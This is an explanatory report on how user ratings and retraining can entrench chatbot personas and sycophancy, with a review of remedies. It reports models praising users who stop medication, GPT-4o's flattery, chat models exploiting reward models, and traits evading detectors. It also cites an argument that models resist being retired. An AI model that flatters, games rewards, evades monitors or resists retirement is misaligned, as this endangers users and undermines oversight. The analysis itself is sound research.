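When imitation did strengthen a trait, small changes in the set-up usually removed the effect. The lucky trait grew when the first model learned from 24 examples and each later one from 30 or 40 replies. With 26 examples at the start, it had almost disappeared by the sixth round. Larger amounts of data made traits persist longer but did not amplify them, and bliss survived for at least 20 rounds.

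Preference training had a much larger effect. The bliss and lucky traits grew strongly, in some runs until the scores were near the maximum. Misanthropy grew moderately, and misalignment barely grew. When each round restarted from the original model, growth mostly stopped. The one exception used a large dataset and a constant learning rate, but its score stopped rising after the second round.

The formula for a single round of training suggests that it matters whether each new round starts from the latest model or the original one. In the earlier example, one round raised the share of companion-style replies from 30% to 54%. If the company keeps training the resulting model on the same preference, the share rises to 76%, 90% and then 96% over the next three rounds. If it goes back to the original model each time, the share is 54% after every round, even with the same users, because the effect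 of training doesn't accumulate in the weights.

That calculation assumes users' tastes stay fixed. If a year with Rosa had made the teacher fonder of companions, his ratings would carry the change into the next round even if the company restarted from the original model. Roe and colleagues couldn't have observed this, because their experiment had no users.

The lack of users is also the main reason for caution about the preference-training result. The researchers assumed that people always prefer the newest model's replies, so the training rewarded whatever direction the model had last moved in. Roe and colleagues acknowledge that real users might stop preferring a model once a trait such as mysticism becomes extreme. The experiment shows that a steady preference can strengthen a trait over several rounds, but not that users have such a preference.

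### What happened to sycophancy?

Roe and colleagues call sycophancy a natural candidate for this kind of growth, since users may consistently prefer agreeable replies. But they tested it only with supervised fine-tuning, and it was not among the four traits in the preference experiment.

Even there, it grew in a few runs. Both models started with scores of about 20, and in some set-ups the score rose and stayed high through the sixth round. The replies turned into praise of the form "You're not just X, you're Y". When users said they had stopped taking their medication or would treat themselves with essential oils instead of having surgery, the models called them brave and didn't advise against it.

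The researchers then repeated the runs that had shown growth. When they reused the first sycophantic model and changed only the random numbers in later rounds, 5 of 40 runs showed amplification. When they also retrained that first model, none of 40 did. Roe and colleagues take this as a sign that amplification is fragile. But the second result is weaker evidence than it seems, because many of the retrained models never properly acquired the trait. Sycophancy appeared quite suddenly at around 14 to 18 training examples, so small random differences in training could leave a model with no sycophancy to amplify. A commercial chatbot that is already somewhat sycophantic would have some from the start.

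Roe and colleagues also argue that amplification tends to be self-defeating, because a model that becomes extreme also becomes incoherent. The luckiest model ended up replying almost entirely in emojis, and hopeless models repeated that they were sorry. Preference training did milder damage, mainly by making sentences much shorter, and a blissful model could still tell a panicking user "I'm holding space for you".

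This protection seems weakest for sycophancy. The most sycophantic models remained fluent while they endorsed dangerous plans, so a company that watched only for garbled text could miss the change. *Bias Amplification* (Wang, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that incoherence will hold traits back. When GPT-2 was repeatedly trained on its own text, its right-leaning political bias kept growing even with measures that prevented the general decline in quality. Different sets of neurons seemed to be responsible for the bias and the decline.

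All these experiments were small. Roe and colleagues used single questions instead of long conversations, a few hundred examples in most rounds, and models with at most 70 billion parameters.

### Why did another experiment find more growth?

Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reached a more worrying conclusion in *Observations and Remedies for Large Language Model Bias in Self-Consuming Performative Loop*. In a "self-consuming" loop, models learn from their predecessors' output. The researchers simulated a company whose model serves one group of users better, so that the other group gradually leaves.

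In the main test, models wrote continuations of news articles, and each new model trained on the continuations. The researchers reduced the share of left-leaning articles among the prompts from 40% to 22% over three rounds, to imitate left-leaning users losing interest. They then had each model continue 1,000 articles, half left-leaning and half right-leaning, and used a classifier to measure the share of continuations that leaned right. An unbiased model would score about 50%. The table gives the figures for Llama 3.1 8B.

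| What the models trained on | Where each round started | Right-leaning at first | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own continuations | Latest model | 55.9% | 71.4% |
| Their own continuations | Original model | 55.9% | 64.9% |
| Human-written articles | Latest model | 55.9% | 59.8% |
| Human-written articles | Original model | 55.9% | 60.9% |

As in the study by Roe and colleagues, building on the latest model led to more growth than restarting each time. But in this study, bias also grew when models only imitated their predecessors, and even when they restarted.

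Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as growth. Under Roe and colleagues' 15-point threshold, the first row would just pass, with a rise of 15.5 points, and the second would fail, with a rise of 9. The scales aren't equivalent, since one counts articles and the other averages a judge's scores, but a study that looked only for large rises would have classed the second row as persistence. The traits also differ. A political lean is a small shift in a tendency the model already has in both directions, whereas bliss is a peculiar style that researchers had to add.

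The simulated users contributed less than the paper's title suggests. In a version with Llama 2, right-leaning continuations rose from 58.0% to 74.0% when left-leaning users gradually left. They rose to 74.6% when the researchers kept the mix of users fixed and used new prompts in each round. So the growth came mainly from models learning from their own text rather than from users leaving. Departures could still cause such growth, because the simulated change in users was modest and lasted only three rounds, but this experiment is poor evidence that they do.

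Wang and colleagues also tried direct preference optimisation, and the bias didn't grow, going from 63.1% to 61.3% when each round built on the last model. This is compatible with Roe and colleagues' apparently opposite result, because the two experiments chose the preferred replies differently. Wang and colleagues chose them for fluency, without regard to politics, while Roe and colleagues always chose the replies from the model with more of the trait. The experiments suggest that repeated preference training strengthens what the preferences reward. Whether it makes a chatbot more like Rosa would then depend on whether people's ratings keep favouring her. There is much better evidence that they favour her flattery than that they favour her fig tree.

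### What happened to GPT-4o in April 2025?

The best-known case outside the laboratory is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew within days. According to OpenAI, the model tried to please users by flattering them, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act impulsively.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and the new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's usual pre-release tests of the model's abilities and behaviour gave generally good results, and the small number of users who tried the model in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't checking for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. OpenAI decided to trust the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

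The rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI is more cautious about the cause than many retellings of the episode. It reports as fact that it added the ratings to the reward, that the A/B tests were favourable and that the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. It believes, but does not report as fact, that the changes together weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback was "likely amplifying" the shift. It also says memory can make sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a broad effect. It has not published a comparison of the same update with and without the ratings,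 which would show how much they mattered.

The explanation is plausible, because a small change in how the rewards are weighted can reverse the direction of training. Suppose a sycophantic reply scores 1.0 lower than a frank one on the primary reward and 1.5 higher on predicted user ratings. Its combined score is 0.25 lower if the primary reward has 70% of the weight, and 0.25 higher if the two rewards have equal weight. With λ at 2, a model that was sycophantic in 10% of its replies would fall to about 6% in the first case and rise to about 16% in the second, with no change in anyone's preferences.

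Users' reactions may also have counted twice, first as part of the reward and then as the reason for releasing the model. If people rate agreeable replies more highly, an A/B test that uses their ratings isn't an independent check on training that relied on the same ratings.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's earlier and shorter explanation, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's relationship with ChatGPT develops over time. OpenAI promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. But people attached to a flattering chatbot may report being satisfied with it for a long time, so this change could strengthen the loop.

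The episode is good evidence that a sycophantic trait can grow sharply in one update, and moderately good evidence that user ratings contributed, but it isn't evidence of a feedback loop running over several versions. OpenAI had released five earlier major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, and its staff had been discussing sycophancy in the model for some time, but it published no measurements showing whether the trait had been growing. The trait also didn't become entrenched. OpenAI noticed the change within days and went back to the earlier weights, which it could do because the change was obvious. The same rise spread over ten updates might have been much harder to spot.

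### How did goblins spread from one personality to the rest?

A stranger case did last through several releases. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI looked into its verbal habits. It found that the word "goblin" had become 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies and "gremlin" 52% more common. This didn't seem alarming, but the increase was even bigger with GPT-5.4.

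"Nerdy", one of several personalities that users could select, produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's replies but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times the rate in all other replies. Its instructions asked for a playful mentor, which explained some of the whimsy. OpenAI then compared replies to the same tasks with and without the creatures. It found that a reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the replies with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

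OpenAI had designed this reward to teach the model a particular style, and it happened to favour goblins. Because the reward was not a user rating, the case shows how a trait can spread through training, but not what people's ratings reward.

Most relevant here, the habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality, which OpenAI had rewarded for it. The same model wrote replies with and without the Nerdy instructions, and rewarding the first kind changed the second. As training went on, mentions of goblins and gremlins rose by nearly the same proportion in both, though they remained much rarer without the instructions. For example, if mentions doubled from 8% to 16% of Nerdy replies, they might double from 0.1% to 0.2% of the others.

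OpenAI describes a loop that could carry such a habit into later models. The reward makes creature metaphors more common in the replies that the model writes during training. The company then uses some of these replies as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which makes the metaphors even more common in the next batch. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. Raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons also appeared too often, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

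OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's replies. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. This is the clearest public example of a habit that began in a selectable persona and grew in a later model without that persona.

It is less clear that reused replies caused the increase. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the source of the problem, so the faulty reward may still have affected it. If Roe and colleagues' results apply here, imitating old replies would mostly have maintained the habit, and the reward would have been the more likely cause of growth. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the two effects. The company has since removed the reward, filtered creature words out of its training data, and added an instruction against goblins to its coding tool, Codex.

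The same thing could happen with a companion. Suppose a company offers a "close friend" personality, and the people who choose it give high ratings to replies that claim to have missed them. Even if the company uses those ratings only to train that personality, the default assistant might begin to say such things occasionally. The teacher's neighbour, who never asked for a friend, would then see some of Rosa's behaviour when he asked why his leaves were yellow. OpenAI took months to trace the goblins, even though they were unusually easy to find by searching for the word. A slight increase in warmth or agreement would be harder to find because there is no single word to search for.

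### Can attachment keep a persona going without training?

In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they had come to see GPT-4o as a friend or partner, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT again in February 2026, amid more protests.

Here users' attachment influenced which persona survived through direct pressure on the company, which kept the old weights in service. No rating had to pass through a reward model. This report classes the outcome as persistence because the restored model was no warmer than before, but not as lock-in, because it lasted only about six months. OpenAI had already removed the sycophantic April update, so these users had grown attached to versions it had chosen to keep.

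Protests could also amplify a persona if a company designed its next model to win back the people who complained. This would give the most attached users even more influence than they have through ratings. Someone who uses a chatbot to fix spreadsheets is unlikely to campaign for its return, and people who found GPT-4o cloying had no reason to speak up once it was gone. The volume of protest therefore shows how strongly some users felt, but not how many did.

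Some people oppose retiring models for reasons other than missing a companion. Fiora Starlight (2026), in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment*, objects partly on behalf of the models, arguing that many of them, especially older Claude models, are strongly averse to being retired. Arguments like this could also persuade a company to keep an old persona available.

### Are newer models more sycophantic?

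If user feedback were steadily making chatbots more sycophantic, newer models should do worse than older ones on the same tests. Results so far are mixed and depend on the kind of sycophancy.

*The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) repeated 50 well-known findings about language models on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. Queen and Zou fitted a trend to each finding and called the finding "expired" if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of that period. Six of the eleven findings about sycophancy and deception had expired. One was the finding that models abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it, once a standard example of sycophancy.

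But one form of sycophancy was among only three of the 50 findings that had become stronger than in the original research. This was the tendency to match praise to the user's preference, such as admiring a poem more because the user said they like it.

This pattern is roughly what one would expect if developers had learned to train models to stand firm on facts while users' ratings continued to reward flattery. Training can check a reply against the answer to a factual question, but a poem provides no such answer. However, Queen and Zou measured the trends, not their causes. The models they studied came from eight developers, who train them in different ways and don't all have millions of users rating replies. Praise could also have increased because developers wanted friendlier models, or because new models learned from the replies of older ones.

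A test that challenges the model only once may also overstate the decline in backing down, because a model that keeps its answer after one "Are you sure?" might still change it after the fifth. *SPINE* (2026) is a test meant to measure sycophancy under sustained pressure. Sustained pressure matters for companion personas because the people most likely to project one tend to have long conversations.

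*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT in its ordinary chat interface and found that GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, less likely to reinforce delusions and less likely to escalate a conversation. The study attributes such differences to companies' choices. GPT-5 still showed substantial bad behaviour, but the drop shows that a company's newer model need not be more sycophantic than its older one, even with the same kind of users. If user feedback was pushing towards sycophancy, other parts of the training outweighed it.

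In the same study, the behaviour of one model completely reversed between two tests done two months apart. Both tests used an API, which lets software send prompts directly. Most researchers test models this way and not through the app that people use. A simple trend based on one test per model could therefore depend heavily on the date of each test.

A model can also behave differently in its app than through its API. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) points out that companies often tune their apps for warmth, supportiveness and rapport, which overlap with some forms of sycophancy. Tests through an API could therefore miss the behaviour that users see and rate. The paper also notes that researchers use the word "sycophancy" for different things, so two studies can report opposite trends without contradicting each other.

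These measurements also cover only half of the question, because a model can stop agreeing with false claims and still become more willing to say that it missed the user or once kept a garden. To find out whether that has happened, researchers would have to run the same long conversations with successive versions of one chatbot in its app and count how often each version claims feelings, friendship or a personal past. Outsiders can no longer run that test on versions that companies have withdrawn.

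## Which remedies work, and what do they cost?

A company can keep learning from its users while trying to stop the feedback loop from entrenching a persona. It can anchor each new model to something outside the loop, change what it rewards, penalise the model when users' tastes change, or shape the persona directly. Several of these methods work in small experiments, mostly against sycophancy. None appears to have been publicly tested with real users over several versions of a chatbot.

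### Anchoring each new model

The simplest anchor is a penalty on large predicted bonuses, represented by d in Hardt's recursion. Hardt shows that when the feedback strength b differs between kinds of reply, retraining settles as long as 1 + d exceeds the largest b. The penalty can also restore a ranking that feedback has reversed. In the earlier example, companion-style replies overtook practical ones, 1.0 to 0.38, because people grew attached to companions. With d at 2, practical replies lead 0.11 to 0.09.

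The drawback is that the chat model learns less from ratings of any kind, because both bonuses are now small. If the company scales the bonuses back up before training the chat model, the feedback grows with them. The company also has to guess how large the penalty should be. In this example, any d below 1 leaves the companion-style replies ahead, and a company that hasn't measured b wouldn't know that.

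Developers also penalise the chat model for moving away from its starting point, and the choice of starting point may matter more than the size of the penalty. In the preference experiments by Roe and colleagues, the penalty was based on each model's distance from the model that started that round. When each round started from the latest model, the starting point already included any earlier change in the trait, and superstitious optimism grew or held steady at most of the penalty strengths they tried. Restarting each round from the original model mostly stopped the growth.

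Restarting is therefore one of the better-supported remedies for amplification, though the experiment had no users. The main drawback is that the company loses anything useful its last model learned and has to teach it to the new model from stored data. If that data includes replies written by earlier models, the new model relearns some of their old habits.

Reference data can guarantee a minimum amount of a desired trait. Suppose a company wants at least 40% of replies to be plain, and half of each round's training data is reference data. If 80% of the reference replies are plain, they supply the 40% by themselves, even if users never choose a plain reply again. In general, the reference data needs a share of at least

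(minimum share wanted) / (fraction of training data that is reference data).

This guarantee holds however users respond, as long as the new model reproduces the mix it was trained on. The same calculation shows when a plan can't offer the guarantee. If reference data made up a third of the total, for example, 120% of it would have to be plain, which is impossible.

Wei and colleagues use a more general version of this condition to find the cheapest mix. For each possible fraction of reference data, their method finds the cheapest content that meets every minimum, then picks the cheapest fraction overall. They tested it on an image generator whose simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes. They aimed to keep frogs, horses, ships and trucks at 8% of the output each, although images of these cost 25 to 30 times as much as images of the cheapest classes.

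| Reference data | Fraction of training data | Cost per round | Rarest protected class after 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 50% | 41,000 | 5.9% |
| Equal amounts of all ten classes | 80% | 65,600 | 9.7% |
| Chosen by the method | 33% | 44,043 | 8.4% |

The method met the target for about a third less than the equal mix that also met it. It did so by devoting almost all of the reference data to the four protected classes, so it protects only classes that someone has listed. A chatbot company would have to decide in advance that, say, frank disagreement needs protecting, and pay people to write good examples of it.

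A company can also filter its models' own replies out of the training data. Hardt gives a simple calculation of how long an inherited habit lasts when models imitate a mix of human text and the previous model's unselected output. If 10% of each round's data is new human text and the rest comes from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human text shrinks by a tenth each round, so about 10% of it remains after 22 rounds. Companies rarely discard data, though. If the company adds each batch to a growing pool, and the first pool was as large as each later batch, 76% of the gap remains after 22 rounds. Removing all the model-written text would close the gap in one round.

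A company that trains on ratings can't remove all of the model's own replies from its data, because the ratings are judgements of those replies. It could remove only the replies that show an unwanted trait, as OpenAI did with goblins, but a trait can spread without any obvious examples. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied preference data that made models sycophantic through its overall pattern rather than any single example (*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). Changing the data alone did not prevent the sycophancy.

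All these remedies pull the model towards an anchor the developer chose, such as the original model or a set of expert replies. They can stop drift, but they can't ensure that the anchor is good. If the original model already flatters people, restarting from it keeps the flattery at the same level. This is a real possibility, since Yang and colleagues found that most of the sycophancy they measured was there before preference training began. With an anchor, the teacher's ratings would have less influence over Rosa, and whoever wrote the reference replies would have more. A company that adopts an anchor should say who chose it and how, because users can no longer correct it by rating replies.

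### Taking the bonus out of agreement

A more targeted approach is to leave the ratings alone and subtract a penalty from the reward when a reply agrees with a user's false belief. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* derives the smallest penalty that stops one round of training from making such agreement more common. With m₁ as the average training weight of agreeing replies and m₀ as that of the others, the penalty is

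max( 0, (1/λ) × log( m₁ / m₀ ) ).

If every agreeing reply earns 1.0, every other reply earns 0.5 and λ is 2, the ratio of the weights is e and the penalty is 0.5, which exactly cancels the gap in reward. When rewards vary, comparing averages isn't enough. In the earlier example, companion-style replies were mostly pleasant and occasionally creepy, and their average reward was slightly lower than that of plain replies. A penalty based on averages would therefore be zero, but the formula gives 0.30 at a λ of 1 because it accounts for the pleasant replies that training would promote.

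The penalty stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs but doesn't reduce it, so a model that agrees with them 30% of the time will go on doing so. Every agreeing reply to a given message gets the same penalty, so training still favours the most pleasing way of agreeing. The penalty doesn't apply to agreement with true beliefs, which is intended, or to claims of friendship, which would need their own penalty. Calculating a separate penalty for every message would be impractical, so the paper also describes a single shared one, which keeps the average rate of agreement constant but allows it to rise on some subjects and fall on others.

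The paper proves these results but doesn't test the penalty. It cites an earlier experiment by Papadatos and Freedman, in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy when a model chose the best of several replies. Agreement is hard to measure because Rosa can take the teacher's side by leaving out his son's reasons, without saying the teacher is right. Training against an imperfect detector still rewards the flattery it misses, so subtler flattery could replace the open kind.

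### Does resisting flattery make a model stubborn?

A model that never gives in to a user will also ignore users who are right. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) separately measured how often four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters gave in to pressure and how often they corrected their mistakes when given evidence. The user insisted on a wrong answer without evidence if the model had answered correctly, and supplied a note with real evidence if it had answered wrongly. Before any extra training, Llama 3.1 gave up 71% of its correct answers under pressure and corrected 61% of its wrong ones when given evidence.

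The researchers then trained the models on preferences for standing firm. On one fact-checking dataset, this cut Llama 3.1's rate of giving in by 33 percentage points, but its rate of correcting mistakes fell by about 50 points. Training on both skills together helped, but it failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. The neurons and attention heads behind the two behaviours overlapped considerably, which may be why suppressing one tends to damage the other.

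This is a serious drawback for a companion. If the teacher shows Rosa a letter from his son explaining that he has been in hospital, she should change her mind about the son. But she would then fail a test that rewards a model just for not changing its answer.

Other experiments suggest that the trade-off isn't inevitable. Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, split the reward into five parts, including resistance to pressure, faithfulness to the context and factual accuracy. Across five models, this reduced sycophancy on all their measures, by up to 17 points on an outside test of a kind of pressure not used in training. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) uses a reward that doesn't require known correct answers. It is based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that uses both an answer and a prediction of how others will answer.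 The reduction in sycophancy seems to come from rewarding rarer answers more. That makes sense when most replies echo the user, but an answer can also be rare because it is wrong.

A company can also reduce sycophancy when the model replies, without any training. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling six models not to be sycophantic helped only moderately and sometimes backfired. Sycophancy fell close to zero when the models worked out what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite, and they still responded to real evidence. For the teacher, the model would work out what it would say if he had called his son thoughtful. This method requires extra computation on every reply. It also leaves the feedback loop in place, because users may give these more balanced replies lower ratings, and training on those ratings would push the model back toward sycophancy.

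Retraining the reward model along with the chat model creates a different problem. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, show that a chat model can learn to exploit its reward model's mistakes, and that feedback on the resulting replies can then reinforce those mistakes. Ordinary training doesn't account for the effect of current replies on later versions of the reward model. Their remedy adds a term for that effect, and it prevented the collapse in simple simulated settings and with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. It targets poor replies that the reward model overrates. If users like being flattered, a reward model that predicts high ratings for flattery isn't making a mistake, so the remedy may do little to reduce flattery.

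### Waiting to see what happens

People rate advice before they know how it turns out, which rewards a chatbot for sounding encouraging. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested collecting ratings after the outcome instead. In the main experiment, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between products whose features only the chatbot could see. One version learned from ratings given straight after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after a language model had simulated what happened next, such as a customer finding that a new television lacked the 8K resolution they needed.

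Even an inaccurate simulation can help, because the chatbot's claims don't affect it. Telling a customer that the television has 8K may change what they buy, but not what the simulation shows them finding when they get home.

The researchers then had 200 people use versions of Llama 3 trained in these two ways.

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
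| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

This is the strongest human evidence for any remedy that changes the ratings themselves. In the first row, people were about equally pleased with both chatbots, although one left the average customer worse off than buying nothing. An A/B test based on immediate ratings can therefore reveal little. On a separate test of sycophancy, however, the benefit was small. The score fell from 0.685 for the original model to 0.667 after training on delayed ratings, and rose to 0.700 after training on immediate ones.

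Shopping suits this method unusually well because the customer soon finds out whether a television has 8K. The participants also chose from a few fixed questions and read prepared answers, so they had no chance to get attached to the chatbot. But if Rosa tells the teacher that his son is selfish, the two may not speak for years, and he may never connect the silence with her advice, or may even be glad of it. To simulate that outcome, the developer would have to decide how family quarrels usually end and what counts as a good ending. Waiting for real outcomes would avoid this, but few people would answer a survey months later, and those who had left the product wouldn't see it.

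Companies could also ask people what they want instead of relying on engagement. As in Milli and colleagues' Twitter study, this might reduce anger but still favour the user's side. Asking what people want in general might work better than asking about each reply. The teacher could say in January that he wants to know when he is being unfair, then give a thumbs-down in March to a reply pointing out that he is. A company could have the model follow the January answer, but this needs testing because people may ask for frankness and then stop using the model when they get it.

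### Penalising changes in users

If the worry is that a chatbot changes its users, a company could estimate the change before release and count it as a cost. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed a way to do this. They first train a model on past choices to predict how people's tastes will develop, then use it to simulate people using a new recommender. The recommender earns credit not only for items people like at the time, but also for how much they would have liked the same items with other tastes:

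value now + ν₁ × (value under their initial tastes) + ν₂ × (value under their "natural" tastes).

The weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the added terms count. "Natural" tastes are those people would have developed if the system had shown them items at random. A recommender that changes people until they like something they would never otherwise have wanted scores well on the first term and badly on the other two.

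The test was a simulation in which users' tastes moved towards whatever was easier to satisfy. The table gives total scores when the system knew exactly how those users changed.

| What the recommender maximised | Value now | Value under initial tastes | Value under "natural" tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term engagement plus the two added terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

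The added terms worked, but engagement was 30% lower than with the unpenalised long-term system. When the recommender had to learn from users' past choices how they change, the loss was 14%, and the penalty still greatly reduced the shifts. Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting where changing users increases engagement, so the results don't show how often real systems change their users.

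The first two rows of the table also suggest a risk in OpenAI's plan to give long-term satisfaction more weight. In this simulation, optimizing over a longer period made the system change people's tastes more, because the gains from each change counted for longer.

A chatbot company could approximate the middle term by fitting a separate reward model to ratings from people's first week. The company could then use that model to check whether the replies that please the teacher now would also have pleased him when he arrived. But some changes in taste are good. He may come to prefer detailed answers because he has learned about soil, and a penalty based on his initial tastes would penalize the chatbot for that change. Using "natural" tastes instead avoids this problem in principle, but it isn't clear what a random chatbot would be, or whether the right comparison is a plain assistant or no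 chatbot at all.

Carroll and colleagues accept that any list of safe changes will leave some out, so the method will also penalise some harmless ones. They suggest combining several imperfect standards rather than relying on one. That is sensible, but someone still has to choose the standards, and people would disagree about whether it is safe for a lonely man to learn to enjoy a chatbot's company.

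### Measuring the feedback

Whether any of this is worth its cost depends on how strong the feedback is. In Hardt's recursion, a company can work that out from three successive predictions, f₀, f₁ and f₂:

b = (1 + d) × (f₂ − f₁) / (f₁ − f₀).

Suppose that, without a penalty, the predicted bonus for companion-style replies goes from 0.20 to 0.36 and then to 0.488. The changes are 0.16 and 0.128, and dividing the second by the first gives a b of 0.8. The company can calculate from this that users' lasting taste accounts for a bonus of only 0.2 and that the loop is pushing the bonus toward 1.0.

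The estimate assumes that nothing else is changing. Suppose the model has no effect on its users, but films and rival products are making companions more popular, and users' own taste rises from 0.20 to 0.36 to 0.488. The company would see the same numbers and wrongly conclude that b is 0.8. Hardt shows that when tastes drift, the ratio isolates the feedback only if one knows something about how they drift. Random error also makes the estimate imprecise. If each of the three bonuses has an independent standard error of 0.03, the standard error of b is about 0.4, too large to distinguish weak feedback from explosive feedback.

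Randomised deployment deals with drift by comparing people at the same time. Gao and colleagues estimate how sensitive data are to the deployed model by deploying slightly different versions and comparing the resulting data. A chatbot company could give one random group a slightly warmer model than another for several months, then ask both groups to judge the same pairs of replies. If the deployed bonuses differed by 0.2 and the groups' tastes then differed by 0.16, b would again be 0.8, and this time films couldn't explain the difference.

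Each person would have to use the same version throughout. Someone who used several, as could happen with Farina and Perdomo's random mixtures, would have tastes that reflected all of them. The company would also have to follow up with people who left, or it would mistake their departure for a change of taste.

A *held-out group* stays on one fixed model while everyone else gets updates. If this group also comes to like companions more, the cause is probably outside the product. Companies would have to keep an old model running and deny some people improvements, perhaps for a year. People in the group may also use other chatbots or read about the new version, which would make the comparison less reliable. These are ordinary difficulties for a long trial, and a company with millions of users could put a small fraction of them in one.

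### Shaping the persona directly

Developers can also look for a persona inside the network. *Persona vectors*, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, are much like the Assistant axis, but each is found by comparing a model's activations when it shows a single trait, such as sycophancy, with its activations when it doesn't. Developers can use the resulting direction to measure whether training is strengthening the trait and to flag training examples likely to strengthen it. They can also push the activations along this direction during training, which reduces the pressure on the weights to change that way, and stop pushing when training ends.

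Fel and colleagues use such directions to change what a model learns from preferences. A network may need to recognise that a reply agrees with the user, but it shouldn't prefer the reply for that reason. Their method therefore adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

total loss = preference loss + k × average of (effect of the sycophancy direction on the preference)².

Here k is the strength of the penalty, and the effect measures how much the model's preference between two replies would change if its internal sycophancy signal changed. In models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, training with the penalty reduced sycophancy on the same preference data that had increased it without the penalty, and general abilities stayed intact. That makes it one of the most promising remedies for a company that wants to keep its users' ratings, since it altered or discarded none of them.

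Training a model against a detector can make the detector stop working. Fel and colleagues write that the trait can move to a different direction, disappear from the layer that developers are watching, or survive in a more complex form that a simple detector can't read. In their sycophancy experiments, fitting a new detector after training was enough to find the signal again. A company should therefore refit its detectors after each round and also check the model's actual replies. The experiments covered only one stage of training, so they don't show whether the method keeps working over many versions.

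*Character training* starts from a written description of the persona. In the version Anthropic has described for Claude, the model writes several replies to a message and ranks them by how well they fit the desired traits, and the developer trains the model on the rankings. This stage uses no user ratings, so users' projections can't enter through it, though they can still enter through any later stage that does use them. Rewarding a chosen style can also favour something unintended, as it did with the goblins. A developer who writes "warm" in the description may also get some of the inaccuracy that Ibrahim and colleagues found in warm models.

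### Tests that can stop a release

After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said it would treat problems with a model's personality as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. This rule, combined with a sycophancy test, might have stopped that update. Apart from delays and false alarms, it has few drawbacks compared with the other remedies. But it works only if the test detects the problem, and problems in a feedback loop are unusually easy to miss.

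Small increases can add up. If the rule blocks any version that scores over three points higher on sycophancy than the last, ten versions that each add two points will all pass, and the model will end up 20 points worse. Also comparing each version with a fixed earlier one would prevent this. The persona may also appear only with some users, as the manipulation did in Williams and colleagues' experiment, so the test needs long conversations, saved memories and users who treat the model as a friend. It should also include users who challenge the model with good evidence, or it will reward models for refusing to change their answers.

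Developers can weaken a test by training on it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that groups differ in which evaluations they keep separate from training. Developers should keep a sycophancy test separate if it can block a launch, and ideally someone outside the team that built the model would run it.

### Should users choose the personality?

Letting people choose between a companion and a plain assistant could keep the companion from those who don't want it. The teacher would get Rosa, his neighbour would get a list of reasons for yellow leaves, and neither man's ratings would have to decide what the other sees. Because the setting is visible, the teacher would also know that he had asked for a friend, whereas a persona that emerges from pooled ratings looks like the product's normal behaviour. The company would learn more from its ratings too, because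 a thumbs-up for warmth means something different when the user asked for warmth.

The argument against letting users choose a setting is that it removes the people who would have held the persona back. In the earlier example, where 60% of ratings came from people who preferred companion-style replies, the share of those replies took about 60 rounds to pass 99%. If the people who prefer plain replies move to another setting, the remaining users choose the companion-style reply 73% of the time, and its share reaches 99% in about ten rounds. The companion persona could become extreme much faster, and the people who would have objected would no longer see it.

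Users may also find a personality more convincing when they have chosen it, as Jayasiriwardene and colleagues' study of personality sliders suggests. Unless the company trains a separate model for each personality, behavior it rewards in one can spread to the others, as the goblins did.

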